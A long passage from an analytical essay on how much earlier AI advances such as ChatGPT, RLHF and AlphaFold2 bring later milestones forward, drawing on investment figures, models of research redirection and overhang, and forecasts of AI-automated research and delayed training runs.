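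Christiano argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because language models were already far better than people believed. He thought something else, most likely the release of GPT-4, would soon have closed that gap. According to Schulman, GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

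The two-stock model shows why the length of that gap matters. Suppose investors respond to what they believe about A, and believe it to be 30% lower than it is. Capital then accumulates 30% more slowly, and since capital makes up half of the combination that sets the long-run path, the field loses 15% of the time the mistake lasts. If GPT-4 would have corrected the mistake 100 days later, ChatGPT brought distant milestones forward by about 15 days. To get eight weeks, the mistake would have had to last a year, and to get sixteen weeks, two years. (The 30% is invented.)

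### Can everyone's effects add up?

Christiano also thought that Habryka's method was too generous in assigning credit. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the transformer and the release of GPT-3 had all affected AI investment. If each got credit on the same scale, he said, their effects would add up to many times the actual variation in investment.

Habryka replied that total AI investment in 2023 would be, at a guess, $200–500 billion, and that it varied by about 50% from year to year, depending on market conditions and which products succeeded. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of this, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

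Christiano then pointed out a flaw in his own argument. The variances of independent effects add, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a $100 billion standard deviation in investment leaves room for 100 separate causes that each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²). By this calculation, Habryka's shares also shrink. If products account for a standard deviation of $50–125 billion, a $10 billion effect explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variance. The objection therefore neither rules out his figure nor supports it.

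Another commenter thought the total was too high. Suppose four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, at $300,000 per employee plus twice as much in equipment. Each would then need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion together. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share of the field, but would also make the $10 billion harder to believe.

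Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted $10 billion as a rise of 2–5%. He guessed that this could bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money came in a single year. Both guesses fit simple arithmetic. A field whose research input grows 2.5-fold a year adds 2% every eight days and 5% every nineteen, so a lasting rise of that size would bring powerful AI forward by at most one to three weeks. A rise that lasts one year would bring it forward by 2–5% of a year, or one to two and a half weeks. Diminishing returns and catch-up from outside growth would reduce that gain.

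Habryka estimated that the ChatGPT release sped up the field by eight to sixteen weeks, while Christiano estimated one to four. Habryka's figure was higher partly because he multiplied the $10 billion investment by three to five, expecting much of it to go directly into pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as people across most tasks. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up progress ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. Multiplying the one to two weeks Christiano attributed to the investment by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so the multiplier explains much of the disagreement, but neither of them had data for it.

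Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the dates. Habryka was most worried about new competitors, because he expected companies as large as Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing AGI labs.

### A few tenths of a percent

Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

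If the time saved persists, a speedup of 0.2% to 0.5% over four years (1,461 days) saves three to seven days. But if outside growth in research input halved time gains every year, as in the earlier AI example, a steady 0.3% speedup over those four years would have left a gain of only a day and a half at the end of 2020, and almost nothing by now.

His estimate of a few days is consistent with his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT, because the first covers one researcher's share of several years of work and the second covers a whole company's decision to release a product.

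### Did Anthropic cost three to five months?

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, June 2023) discusses ways to reduce the danger from AI, including having a careful company succeed at the frontier. One commenter objected that such companies make the race worse. He guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. He argued that the figure was probably higher, because earlier products bring earlier investment, talent and demand for chips.

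Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. The companies already active before ChatGPT had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the meantime.

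He distinguished two ways investment might respond. ChatGPT may have created as much excitement as investors could act on, with only time limiting how fast money and people could arrive, so starting that inflow three months sooner would bring all of it forward by three months. Or investment may depend on how capable the best visible systems are, so the date of ChatGPT hardly matters as long as GPT-4 arrives on schedule. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. He also doubted that the total effect could exceed three months, since the investment and talent the commenter listed would almost certainly have arrived anyway before transformative AI.

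The commenter gave no evidence for his estimate of three to five months, and it looks too high even on Habryka's assumptions. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks for the entire effect of releasing ChatGPT, while Anthropic could at most have changed when OpenAI released it. For the commenter to be right, OpenAI must have moved up its releases by at least three to five months, and nearly all of that time must have carried through to every later milestone.

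### Overhang

Christiano also applies his argument that early gains slow later progress to spending. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, spent less on them, and then raised their spending more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. AI researchers call such pent-up progress an overhang. He wanted training runs to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion by the time AI became transformative, because a field that is already spending heavily has less room for a sudden jump.

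He guessed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that if the world slowed AI by a year, it would later make up half a year, or perhaps two thirds, as researchers picked the easy improvements faster. That implies a pass-through of between a third and a half. Diminishing returns alone can't shrink a delay, so the catch-up has to come from something that keeps growing during the slowdown.

In the two-stock model, that something is capital. Suppose knowledge stops growing for a year and then both stocks follow the usual equations again.

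| Capital during the pause | Lasting delay | Share of the year repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 12 months | None |
| Grows as fast as the frozen knowledge supports | 6.9 months | 43% |
| Grows as if there were no pause | 5 months | 59% |

Christiano's guess fits the bottom row, in which chip factories keep running regardless. He said a pause would be clearly harmful if companies used it to build up hardware, but he expected Nvidia to make fewer chips if AI companies stopped buying them.

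*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, applies that last point more broadly. A pause in training large models would reduce demand for chips, algorithms, infrastructure and new recruits, so all of these would grow more slowly. Much of the remaining work also has to happen in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after the pause as it would have without one. On this argument, the field is closer to the table's top row.

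A commenter on the essay gave the example of a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better, would make computation 64 times cheaper, and better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64. If companies also doubled their spending on the largest training run each year, the first run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it. The commenter thought such a jump was dangerous in itself. But the calculation assumes that the pause doesn't slow any of these trends, and without a pause the same trends would have produced an equally large run by the same date. The jump could therefore at most make up for the whole delay, and could not put the field ahead of where it would have been without the pause.

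The trends might continue if governments capped only the largest training runs, which several commenters thought was the most realistic kind of pause. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and hobbyists would keep making those models faster. One commenter doubted that even a broad pause would discourage recruits unless it lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue.

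History offers little support for a strong rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that had paused and then caught up quickly, and answers its title question with "No." Its discussion mentions a partial case in land speed records, where the faster progress didn't last. The US Navy's tonnage between the world wars followed a somewhat similar pattern, but no other great power's navy did, and a navy's size depends more on international tension than on technology. These cases may be poor guides to AI, whose main input also has large markets outside AI.

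An early success that helps a lab buy a larger share of the world's computing power sooner can also leave it less room to expand later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may hold so much that they can grow only as fast as total production does. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

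### What the investment figures can settle

AI investment fell in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It should have jumped that year if ChatGPT's release had been enough to draw in more money.

| Year | Global corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Of which private investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 253 | 113 |
| 2023 | 201 | 104 |
| 2024 | 253 | 151 |
| 2025 | 582 | 345 |

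The fall doesn't refute Habryka, because investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT. His guesses about the totals were also fairly accurate. He put investment in startups and other new organisations at about $100 billion, and Stanford HAI recorded $104 billion of private investment.

The Stanford figures cover acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings. They leave out what large companies spend on their own data centres, which has grown much more steadily. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that this spending has grown 70% a year across Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. If that growth continued, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026.

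For the four largest of these companies, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts 2025 spending at $359 billion, while Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) puts it at about $410 billion. One reason for the difference may be that companies differ over whether to count leased equipment. The difference of about $51 billion is roughly five times the effect that Christiano and Habryka were arguing about.

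ChatGPT's effect on investment is hard to isolate. John Dinsdale, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, dates the building boom to its launch, and chip sales surged in 2023. But GPT-4 came out within months, image generators were also attracting investors, and rising interest rates made money scarcer everywhere. There is also no comparable industry unaffected by ChatGPT to measure against.

The yearly totals couldn't settle the dispute even without those complications. Suppose ChatGPT had shifted the whole curve of private investment earlier. At the growth rate between 2024 and 2025, a shift of one week, the low end of Christiano's range, would account for about $5 billion of the 2025 total, and a shift of sixteen weeks, the high end of Habryka's, would account for about $77 billion. Private investment fell by $9 billion in 2023 and rose by $193 billion in 2025, so normal yearly variation could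 hide either amount.

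## Effort redirected from other work

Investment totals measure new money, but an early advance also attracts people who already work in the field. When they switch to the new idea, follow-up work on it comes sooner, while results from the work they left may come later.

Suppose a field has 200 researchers, half in speech recognition and half in robotics. The next milestone in each area needs 200 researcher-years of work, so both arrive after two years. If a promising idea in speech leads 50 roboticists to switch at the start, speech has 150 people and reaches its milestone after 1.33 years. By then the 50 remaining roboticists have done 67 researcher-years of work and have 133 left. If all 200 researchers then work on robotics, they need another eight months, so the robotics milestone still arrives at two years.

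Progress in speech comes eight months earlier, and robotics is not delayed. Nobody has worked any faster, because the same people have done the same 400 researcher-years of work in a different order.

This assumes that 50 people contribute as much in a crowded line as in an empty one. If extra researchers bring diminishing returns (a λ below 1), speech gains less than robotics loses. With λ at 0.75 and the same baseline, a line of 150 people makes 1.36 times the progress of a line of 100, and a line of 50 makes 0.59 times as much. Speech then arrives after 1.48 years and robotics after 2.14, about seven weeks late.

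The idea may also save work. If it cuts 50 researcher-years from the speech milestone, the field has 350 left to do and, with constant returns, finishes robotics at 1.75 years.

| What happens | Speech milestone | Robotics milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 2.00 years | 2.00 years |
| 50 move, constant returns | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 50 move, λ = 0.75 | 1.48 | 2.14 |
| 50 move and the idea saves 50 researcher-years, constant returns | 1.00 | 1.75 |
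| 50 move and the idea saves 50 researcher-years, λ = 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| 50 move and all 150 stay in speech, constant returns | 1.33 | 4.00 |

With λ at 0.75, the idea has to save about 30 researcher-years of speech work for robotics to arrive on time. The last row matters most, because a successful idea usually opens up further work, and the researchers who switched to it may never return to their earlier work.

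The table compares the field with one in which nobody ever moves. But if the idea was coming anyway, people also move into speech in the baseline. Suppose λ is 0.75, the idea saves no work, and in the baseline it arrives half a year later and attracts the same 50 people. The early arrival then brings speech forward by seven weeks and delays robotics by only 13 days. The pass-through is 0.26 for speech and −0.07 for robotics.

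### Counting the lines that lost people

To tell acceleration from redirection, we have to count the output of the whole field, including the lines of research that lost people. In the example with diminishing returns, work on speech speeds up by 36%, but work on both lines combined slows down by 2.5%.

Counting milestones on a single date can make the rush look better or worse for the field than it is. After 18 months, the field with the rush has reached one milestone and the baseline has reached none. After 25 months, the baseline has reached both, while the field with the rush still has only one.

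Comparing the line of research that gained effort with the one that lost it is also a mistake, because it counts every move twice. If 20 papers move from one group of 100 to another group of 100, the groups end up with 80 and 120. The second group now publishes 50% more than the first, but the total is still 200. Most of the evidence on redirection comes from comparisons of this kind.

### Why researchers crowd into the same line

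Researchers may crowd into one line of research even when they would achieve more together by spreading out. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each of two periods, a researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them.

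If both researchers begin with the valuable problem, they have a 75% chance of solving it by the end and a 25% chance of solving the other. If they split up in the first period, the chances are 69% and 49%. Splitting up is worth slightly more in total, 2.55 against 2.50. But once one researcher has chosen the valuable problem, the second expects 1.25 from joining and 0.90 from working on the less valuable one. Joining raises the second researcher's expected payoff by 0.35 and lowers the first's by 0.40.

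The full model has many problems and a fixed number of researchers, who crowd into the better problems until every problem that anyone works on offers each researcher the same expected reward. A planner would instead consider how much one more researcher adds, which is less than the average reward because the newcomer lowers the others' chances of success. In one calculation, where a few problems are worth far more than the rest and nobody moves after a discovery, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the one researchers choose.

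Hopenhayn and Squintani expect the losses to be much larger when researchers can switch between lines of research. Each success forces everyone else in that line to bear the cost of switching, and researchers ignore the value of leaving a good problem for later. Patents don't help, since inventors in the model already receive the full value of what they find. The losses arise because nobody owns the unsolved problems. Researchers in the model are also drawn to easy problems, so an early idea that makes one line easier would attract many of them even if the results were worth no more than before.

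Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find two other reasons firms choose projects badly. Firms race towards easy but less valuable projects because a rival might take them first, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. To correct this, a policymaker would have to know about inventions that people could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only the inventions people did make. According to another version of the abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution (2017), these rewards may do worse than no policy at all.

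Whether crowding itself is wasteful depends on the returns to extra researchers, as in the speech and robotics example. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that Bryan and Lemus assume researchers can switch lines freely and never duplicate one another's work. Under those assumptions, the best plan puts everyone on the most valuable line and then moves them all to the next. Firms can still concentrate on the wrong line.

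Academic researchers also compete for space at conferences, where the rules can add to the crowding. Several large AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific. These five came to dominate the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The simulation uses invented settings, so it shows only that this could happen.

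### Genes that Celera held

Celera's race with the public Human Genome Project created a natural experiment in pushing researchers away from a topic. The two groups used different methods, so each sequenced some genes before the other, according to NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*. Celera held intellectual property rights over the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project resequenced them.

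Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that later research and product development were 20–30% lower on the Celera genes. The effect lasted after the restrictions ended, even though the Celera genes should have caught up if researchers had only been waiting for free access.

The comparison can't show whether researchers abandoned this work or did it on other genes. For example, two matched groups of genes might each have led to 100 results without the restriction. If researchers drop 25 results on the Celera genes, the counts are 75 and 100. If they move 14 results to the other genes instead, the counts are 86 and 114. The Celera genes have about 25% fewer results in both cases, but the total falls by 25 in the first and doesn't change in the second. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a short restriction can steer researchers for years, but the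 loss to genetics as a whole could be anywhere from nothing to the full shortfall on the Celera genes.

### Fields that lost a star

A prominent scientist can also keep people out of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, but other scientists published 8.6% more on average. Those extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and often came from scientists new to the subfield.

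An early advance can create such a star. The advance may then attract the discoverer's collaborators and discourage outsiders, who would have approached the subject differently. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

The newcomers must have worked on something else before, however, and may have published less on it after they moved. The 8.6% is a gain for the subfields that lost a star, and showing a gain for the life sciences as a whole would require counting papers in the newcomers' old subjects too.

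### What AlphaFold did to laboratory work

AlphaFold2 is a good test because it surprised biologists. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that the system could predict protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments measure them. In July 2021 it released the code and 365,000 predicted structures. Solving one structure in the lab can take months or years and cost $100,000, so we might expect structural biologists to have moved on to other work.

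Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that researchers mostly did not shift effort away from determining protein structures experimentally after AlphaFold2 was released in July 2021. They deposited experimental structures at about the same rate as before and were still starting new projects. Many used AlphaFold2's predictions as templates for interpreting their own X-ray data.

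A total can stay flat while effort shifts from some proteins to others. Mohnen and Gans (2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*) compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins with known structures rose by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved.

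If the total stayed level while well-predicted proteins gained on the rest, effort moved from the rest to the well-predicted ones. But Hill and Stein also checked how confident AlphaFold2 was about the proteins that biologists chose to study. Its average confidence fell by about one point, whereas a typical protein differs from the average by more than ten. A large move towards well-predicted proteins should have raised the average. They also cite Qian (2026), who found that within narrow classes of protein, biologists moved away from the best-predicted ones.

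A third study, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Mohnen and Gans. It measured the share of each project's structures that came from new groups of proteins. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped when AlphaFold2 came out. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins it predicts well.

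The studies' results differ partly because they use different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its own past, so they include the proteins that lost attention, but they have to assume that the earlier decline would have continued. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another in the same years, which removes field-wide trends but can count effort twice when it moves from one protein to another. The groups also define a new protein differently. It is therefore still unclear which way effort moved, and there is little sign of a large rise in the total.

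Sun and colleagues suggest that whether a tool moves researchers toward familiar or unfamiliar proteins depends on where it helps most. Suppose a familiar protein is worth 1 to a researcher and an unfamiliar one is worth 5, with success rates of 40% and 5%. The familiar protein is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.40 against 0.25. A tool that raises the success rates to 60% and 15% makes the unfamiliar protein better, at 0.75 against 0.60. A tool that raises them to 80% and 6% instead widens the familiar protein's advantage, to 0.80 against 0.30. The same reasoning would apply to an early AI method, depending on whether it helps most with problems people already understand.

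Redirection can also affect the next AI system. Mohnen and Gans found that structures of proteins from new families or with new kinds of fold became less common, while structures showing proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules became more common. Later prediction systems will learn from these structures, so good predictions of how drugs bind may come sooner and good predictions of unfamiliar proteins may come later.

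Biologists who use structures in other research turned towards less familiar proteins. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins without an experimental structure rose 16–25% relative to papers on proteins with one, and 35–40% by 2024. Proteins with a structure were only 8% of the sample but had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the two groups had roughly equal shares of the literature. A relative rise of 20% could therefore mean either that the total number of papers grew by 10%, or that the total stayed the same and about one paper in 22 moved to proteins without a structure.

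Early drug research showed no such redirection of effort in the first three years, although those estimates are imprecise. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) links 550,000 publications by almost 2 million researchers to AlphaFold2, directly or indirectly. Those totals measure the system's reach, but not what the researchers would have published without it.

### Moves between topics in AI

Many computer scientists have moved into AI. Lu and colleagues assigned each author a main subfield for each year and found 918,862 changes of subfield between 1990 and 2025, 54% of them into AI. Some people also left AI, but these departures were at most 46% of the changes, so the net inflow was somewhere between 70,000 and 494,000 moves.

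The people most likely to switch were mid-career researchers who had published more than about 80% of their colleagues had. The lines of research they left therefore probably lost a larger share of their output than of their researchers. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that most authors kept to fairly stable topics from one period to the next. Of the 15 largest flows between topics, most ended in AI and only three began there.

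AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, but the number of papers outside AI fell only if the whole field grew by less than about a third. The lower rate of new ideas outside AI, compared with before 2012, is better evidence of a loss. Lu and colleagues measure this rate by tracking new nouns in abstracts.

A count of the whole field can add to the study of how language models spread within AI. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five leading conferences by topic.

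| Year | All papers | With a language-model keyword | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Over 8,393 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 16,080 |

The number of papers on language models grew more than tenfold in three years, while the number on everything else nearly doubled. The surge therefore didn't shrink the rest of the field's output by this measure, and new entrants must account for much of the growth. Paper counts are a crude measure, though, because conferences choose how many papers to accept and a paper in 2025 may contain more or less progress than one in 2022.

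Some topics did lose share. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while the conference grew to 2.75 times its 2022 size, so translation's share fell by almost two thirds. This did not necessarily delay translation's milestones, because general language models can also translate. If they saved translation researchers enough work, the field could have reached those milestones sooner despite losing people, just as robotics would if the speech idea saved enough work.

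Conference counts can also make a researcher who sends the same kind of paper to a different conference look like one who has abandoned a line of work. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) separates the two cases by splitting each shift into a part due to authors who took up different topics and a part due to topics that people now publish elsewhere.

Reasoning models are too recent for much of this evidence. Khanbayov and Kurban's data end in 2025, the first full year after OpenAI previewed o1. They list reasoning among the topics that may surge between 2026 and 2028, based on warning signs set using data up to 2021. When tested on later years, these signs identified 63% of the surges, but only 27% of the topics flagged went on to surge. Much of what happens inside companies also doesn't appear in conference papers. If a lab moved half its staff to reasoning and published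 nothing, the loss to its other projects would not appear in any of these counts.

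## Research done by AI systems, and models of delayed training

Counts of papers and staff also miss the research that AI systems now do inside the labs. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, Anthropic's AI must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate it reached before AI helped much with research, and that help, rather than extra computing power, must plausibly explain the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and relies on METR's investigation of Anthropic but took no part in it.

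The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI need not speed up progress as a whole. He says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies ship software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck. METR's investigation bears on this objection because it looked at how much AI was speeding up research, though at only one company.

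### How a lead fades when AI does the research

The time gained from an early advance shrinks at the rate of outside growth. If a lab doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. That growth comes from the knowledge stock, so it doesn't shrink the time gained. Buying twice as many chips also lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers, but this is outside growth if the lab would have bought the chips anyway.

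Suppose new chips double research output every year, and better AI doubles it again. A lead in time still halves every year, because only the growth from chips shrinks it. But the field finishes in three years the work that would have taken five with chips alone. Over that work, a two-month lead halves three times instead of five, which leaves about eight days instead of two. If labs also hire fewer people because AI does their work, growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff slows, and the lead also shrinks more slowly each year.

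How much of a lead remains depends on how good AI becomes at research. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong author ronbodkin (2026), adapts a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The adapted model separates the skill of judging whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale from the skill of judging whether the measured gain reflects anything useful. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model's date for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, that date is February 2029.

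Computing power grows by about 180% a year in both cases, regardless of AI progress. With the λ of 0.75 used earlier, a two-month gain in November 2026 would shrink to 39 days by June 2027 and 11 days by February 2029.

### Software feedback on fixed chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens if AI takes over all AI research while the number of chips stays constant. With no new chips there is no outside growth, so a one-off gain should bring every later milestone forward by the same amount.

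In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and progress slows down. In the other, it takes 1.5 times as many, and progress accelerates until, in theory, it becomes infinite after eight months. Now suppose someone has an idea worth one paper on the first day.

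| Efficiency doubling | Slowing version | With the early idea | Accelerating version | With the early idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 2 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 1 |
| Second | Month 5 | Month 4 | Month 3.5 | Month 2.5 |
| Third | Month 9.5 | Month 8.5 | Month 4.6 | Month 3.6 |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | Month 8 | Month 7 |

Every date, including the date of the explosion, comes a month earlier. If the idea came when four AI researchers were running, it would save only a week, because they could have written that paper in a week.

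Progress accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that it is between 1 and 4. That is higher than most estimates for AI research, partly because Eth and Davidson allow for improvements that measures of efficiency miss.

The return changes how much time a discovery saves if it makes research permanently faster, but not how much of a one-off gain lasts. Suppose the AI researchers write 10% faster from the start. In the accelerating version, the explosion comes after 7.3 months instead of 8, so no milestone can arrive more than 22 days early. In the slowing version, the third doubling arrives 26 days early, and the lead keeps growing after that. A permanent speedup has less time to build a lead in a field that is about to explode.

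Eth and Davidson name limited computing power for experiments and months-long training runs as obstacles to this feedback. They think labs could plausibly work around both, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Long runs would still make the effect of an early idea uneven. Suppose a lab starts a run every three months and can't add ideas to one already under way. An idea that comes two months early has a two in three chance of being ready for an earlier run, which puts it to use three months sooner. Otherwise it is used no sooner, so the average gain is still two months.

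### Progress that follows computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume nearly the opposite, that computing power for experiments is the only research input that matters. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the computing power that OpenAI spent on experiments and training grew at nearly the same rate.

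In their model, software improves only as fast as experiments allow. Once growth is steady, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its computing power would grow more slowly after about 2028. On that projection, AI would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

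As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used much the same training methods at every size. Time horizon rose with training computation along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot, as the researchers' model predicts, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between computation and capability, but doesn't show that experiments are the only thing limiting new ideas.

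A lead fades fastest under this assumption, because all the growth in research input comes from outside. If computing power doubles every seven months and λ is 0.75, a gain halves about every nine months, and ten days of a two-month gain remain after two years. Whitfill and colleagues derive the same half-life in a different way, calculating that growth would return to its normal rate after a disturbance with a half-life "on the order of months".

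A shortage of chips wouldn't help the lead last until a given milestone. If computing power grew half as fast, the lead would take twice as long to halve, but the field would also take twice as long to reach any given time horizon, so the same fraction of the lead would remain.

If Cotra is right about Anthropic, the assumption has already failed there, because the company's threshold excludes acceleration caused by computing power. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model stops working once AI labour drives progress by itself. They also sketch a version with human researchers, in which halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

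That version can also show how strong the feedback would be if AI replaced those researchers. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which labour makes up about two thirds of research input and the return to research is 0.95. If the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to software efficiency while the chips for experiments stayed fixed, each doubling of efficiency would add only two thirds of a doubling to research input. The effective return would be two thirds of 0.95, or about 0.64, so progress would slow down. Progress would accelerate only if the return to research were above 1.5, which is well within Eth and Davidson's range.

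### Limits on working in parallel

Both models assume that extra research input always speeds up progress. Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. He proposes that progress depends on either the researchers and other inputs or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer.

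If that technology improves as fast as research input grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Suppose a lab can run 1,000 AI researchers but coordinate only 600. Extra chips then add nothing, so growth in chips no longer counts as outside growth, and an existing lead stops fading. An idea that lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips also saves no time until the lab can coordinate them. A better way to coordinate them would help immediately. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. As on a critical path, an idea brings later milestones forward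 only if it eases the constraint that is limiting progress.

Faster chips would loosen some of these limits. Training runs and experiments include computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and faster chips can shorten that wait, though extra chips can't. If chipmakers would have produced the faster chips on the same dates anyway, those chips are a source of outside growth and the lead starts to fade again.

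Copies of one AI model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Narayanan likewise expects ideas to become more alike as researchers everywhere use similar models. This would affect both own advancement and pass-through. Labs whose AI systems think alike would probably find the same idea at about the same time, so the first lab would be only slightly early. But an idea that all the systems tend to miss could go undiscovered for much longer.

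Researchers have barely studied how many AI systems can usefully work together. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

### One training run, six weeks late

Simulations of slower AI development estimate how far a change in timing carries forward. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while other research continued. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

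The implied pass-through is 2/42 to 3/42, or about 5% to 7%. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even if the true delay were twice as long, the pass-through would be only 10% to 14%.

Outside growth in computing power explains little of why a six-week delay to the training run sets the milestone back only two or three days. The AI Futures Project, like ronbodkin, uses a fixed projection of computing power, which grows about 2.8-fold a year. If all research had stopped for six weeks, with the milestone six months away and λ at 0.75, that growth would have shrunk the delay to about four weeks. Most of the further reduction, to two or three days, must come from the research that continues while the training run waits.

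Some of the research done during a delay improves the delayed run itself. annawang (2026) warns in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that delaying training "results in an algorithmic overhang". Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, six weeks of research would make the postponed run about 15% more efficient. The lab mainly loses the new model's help with research during those weeks, when it still has the old model.

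### A wait for every new model

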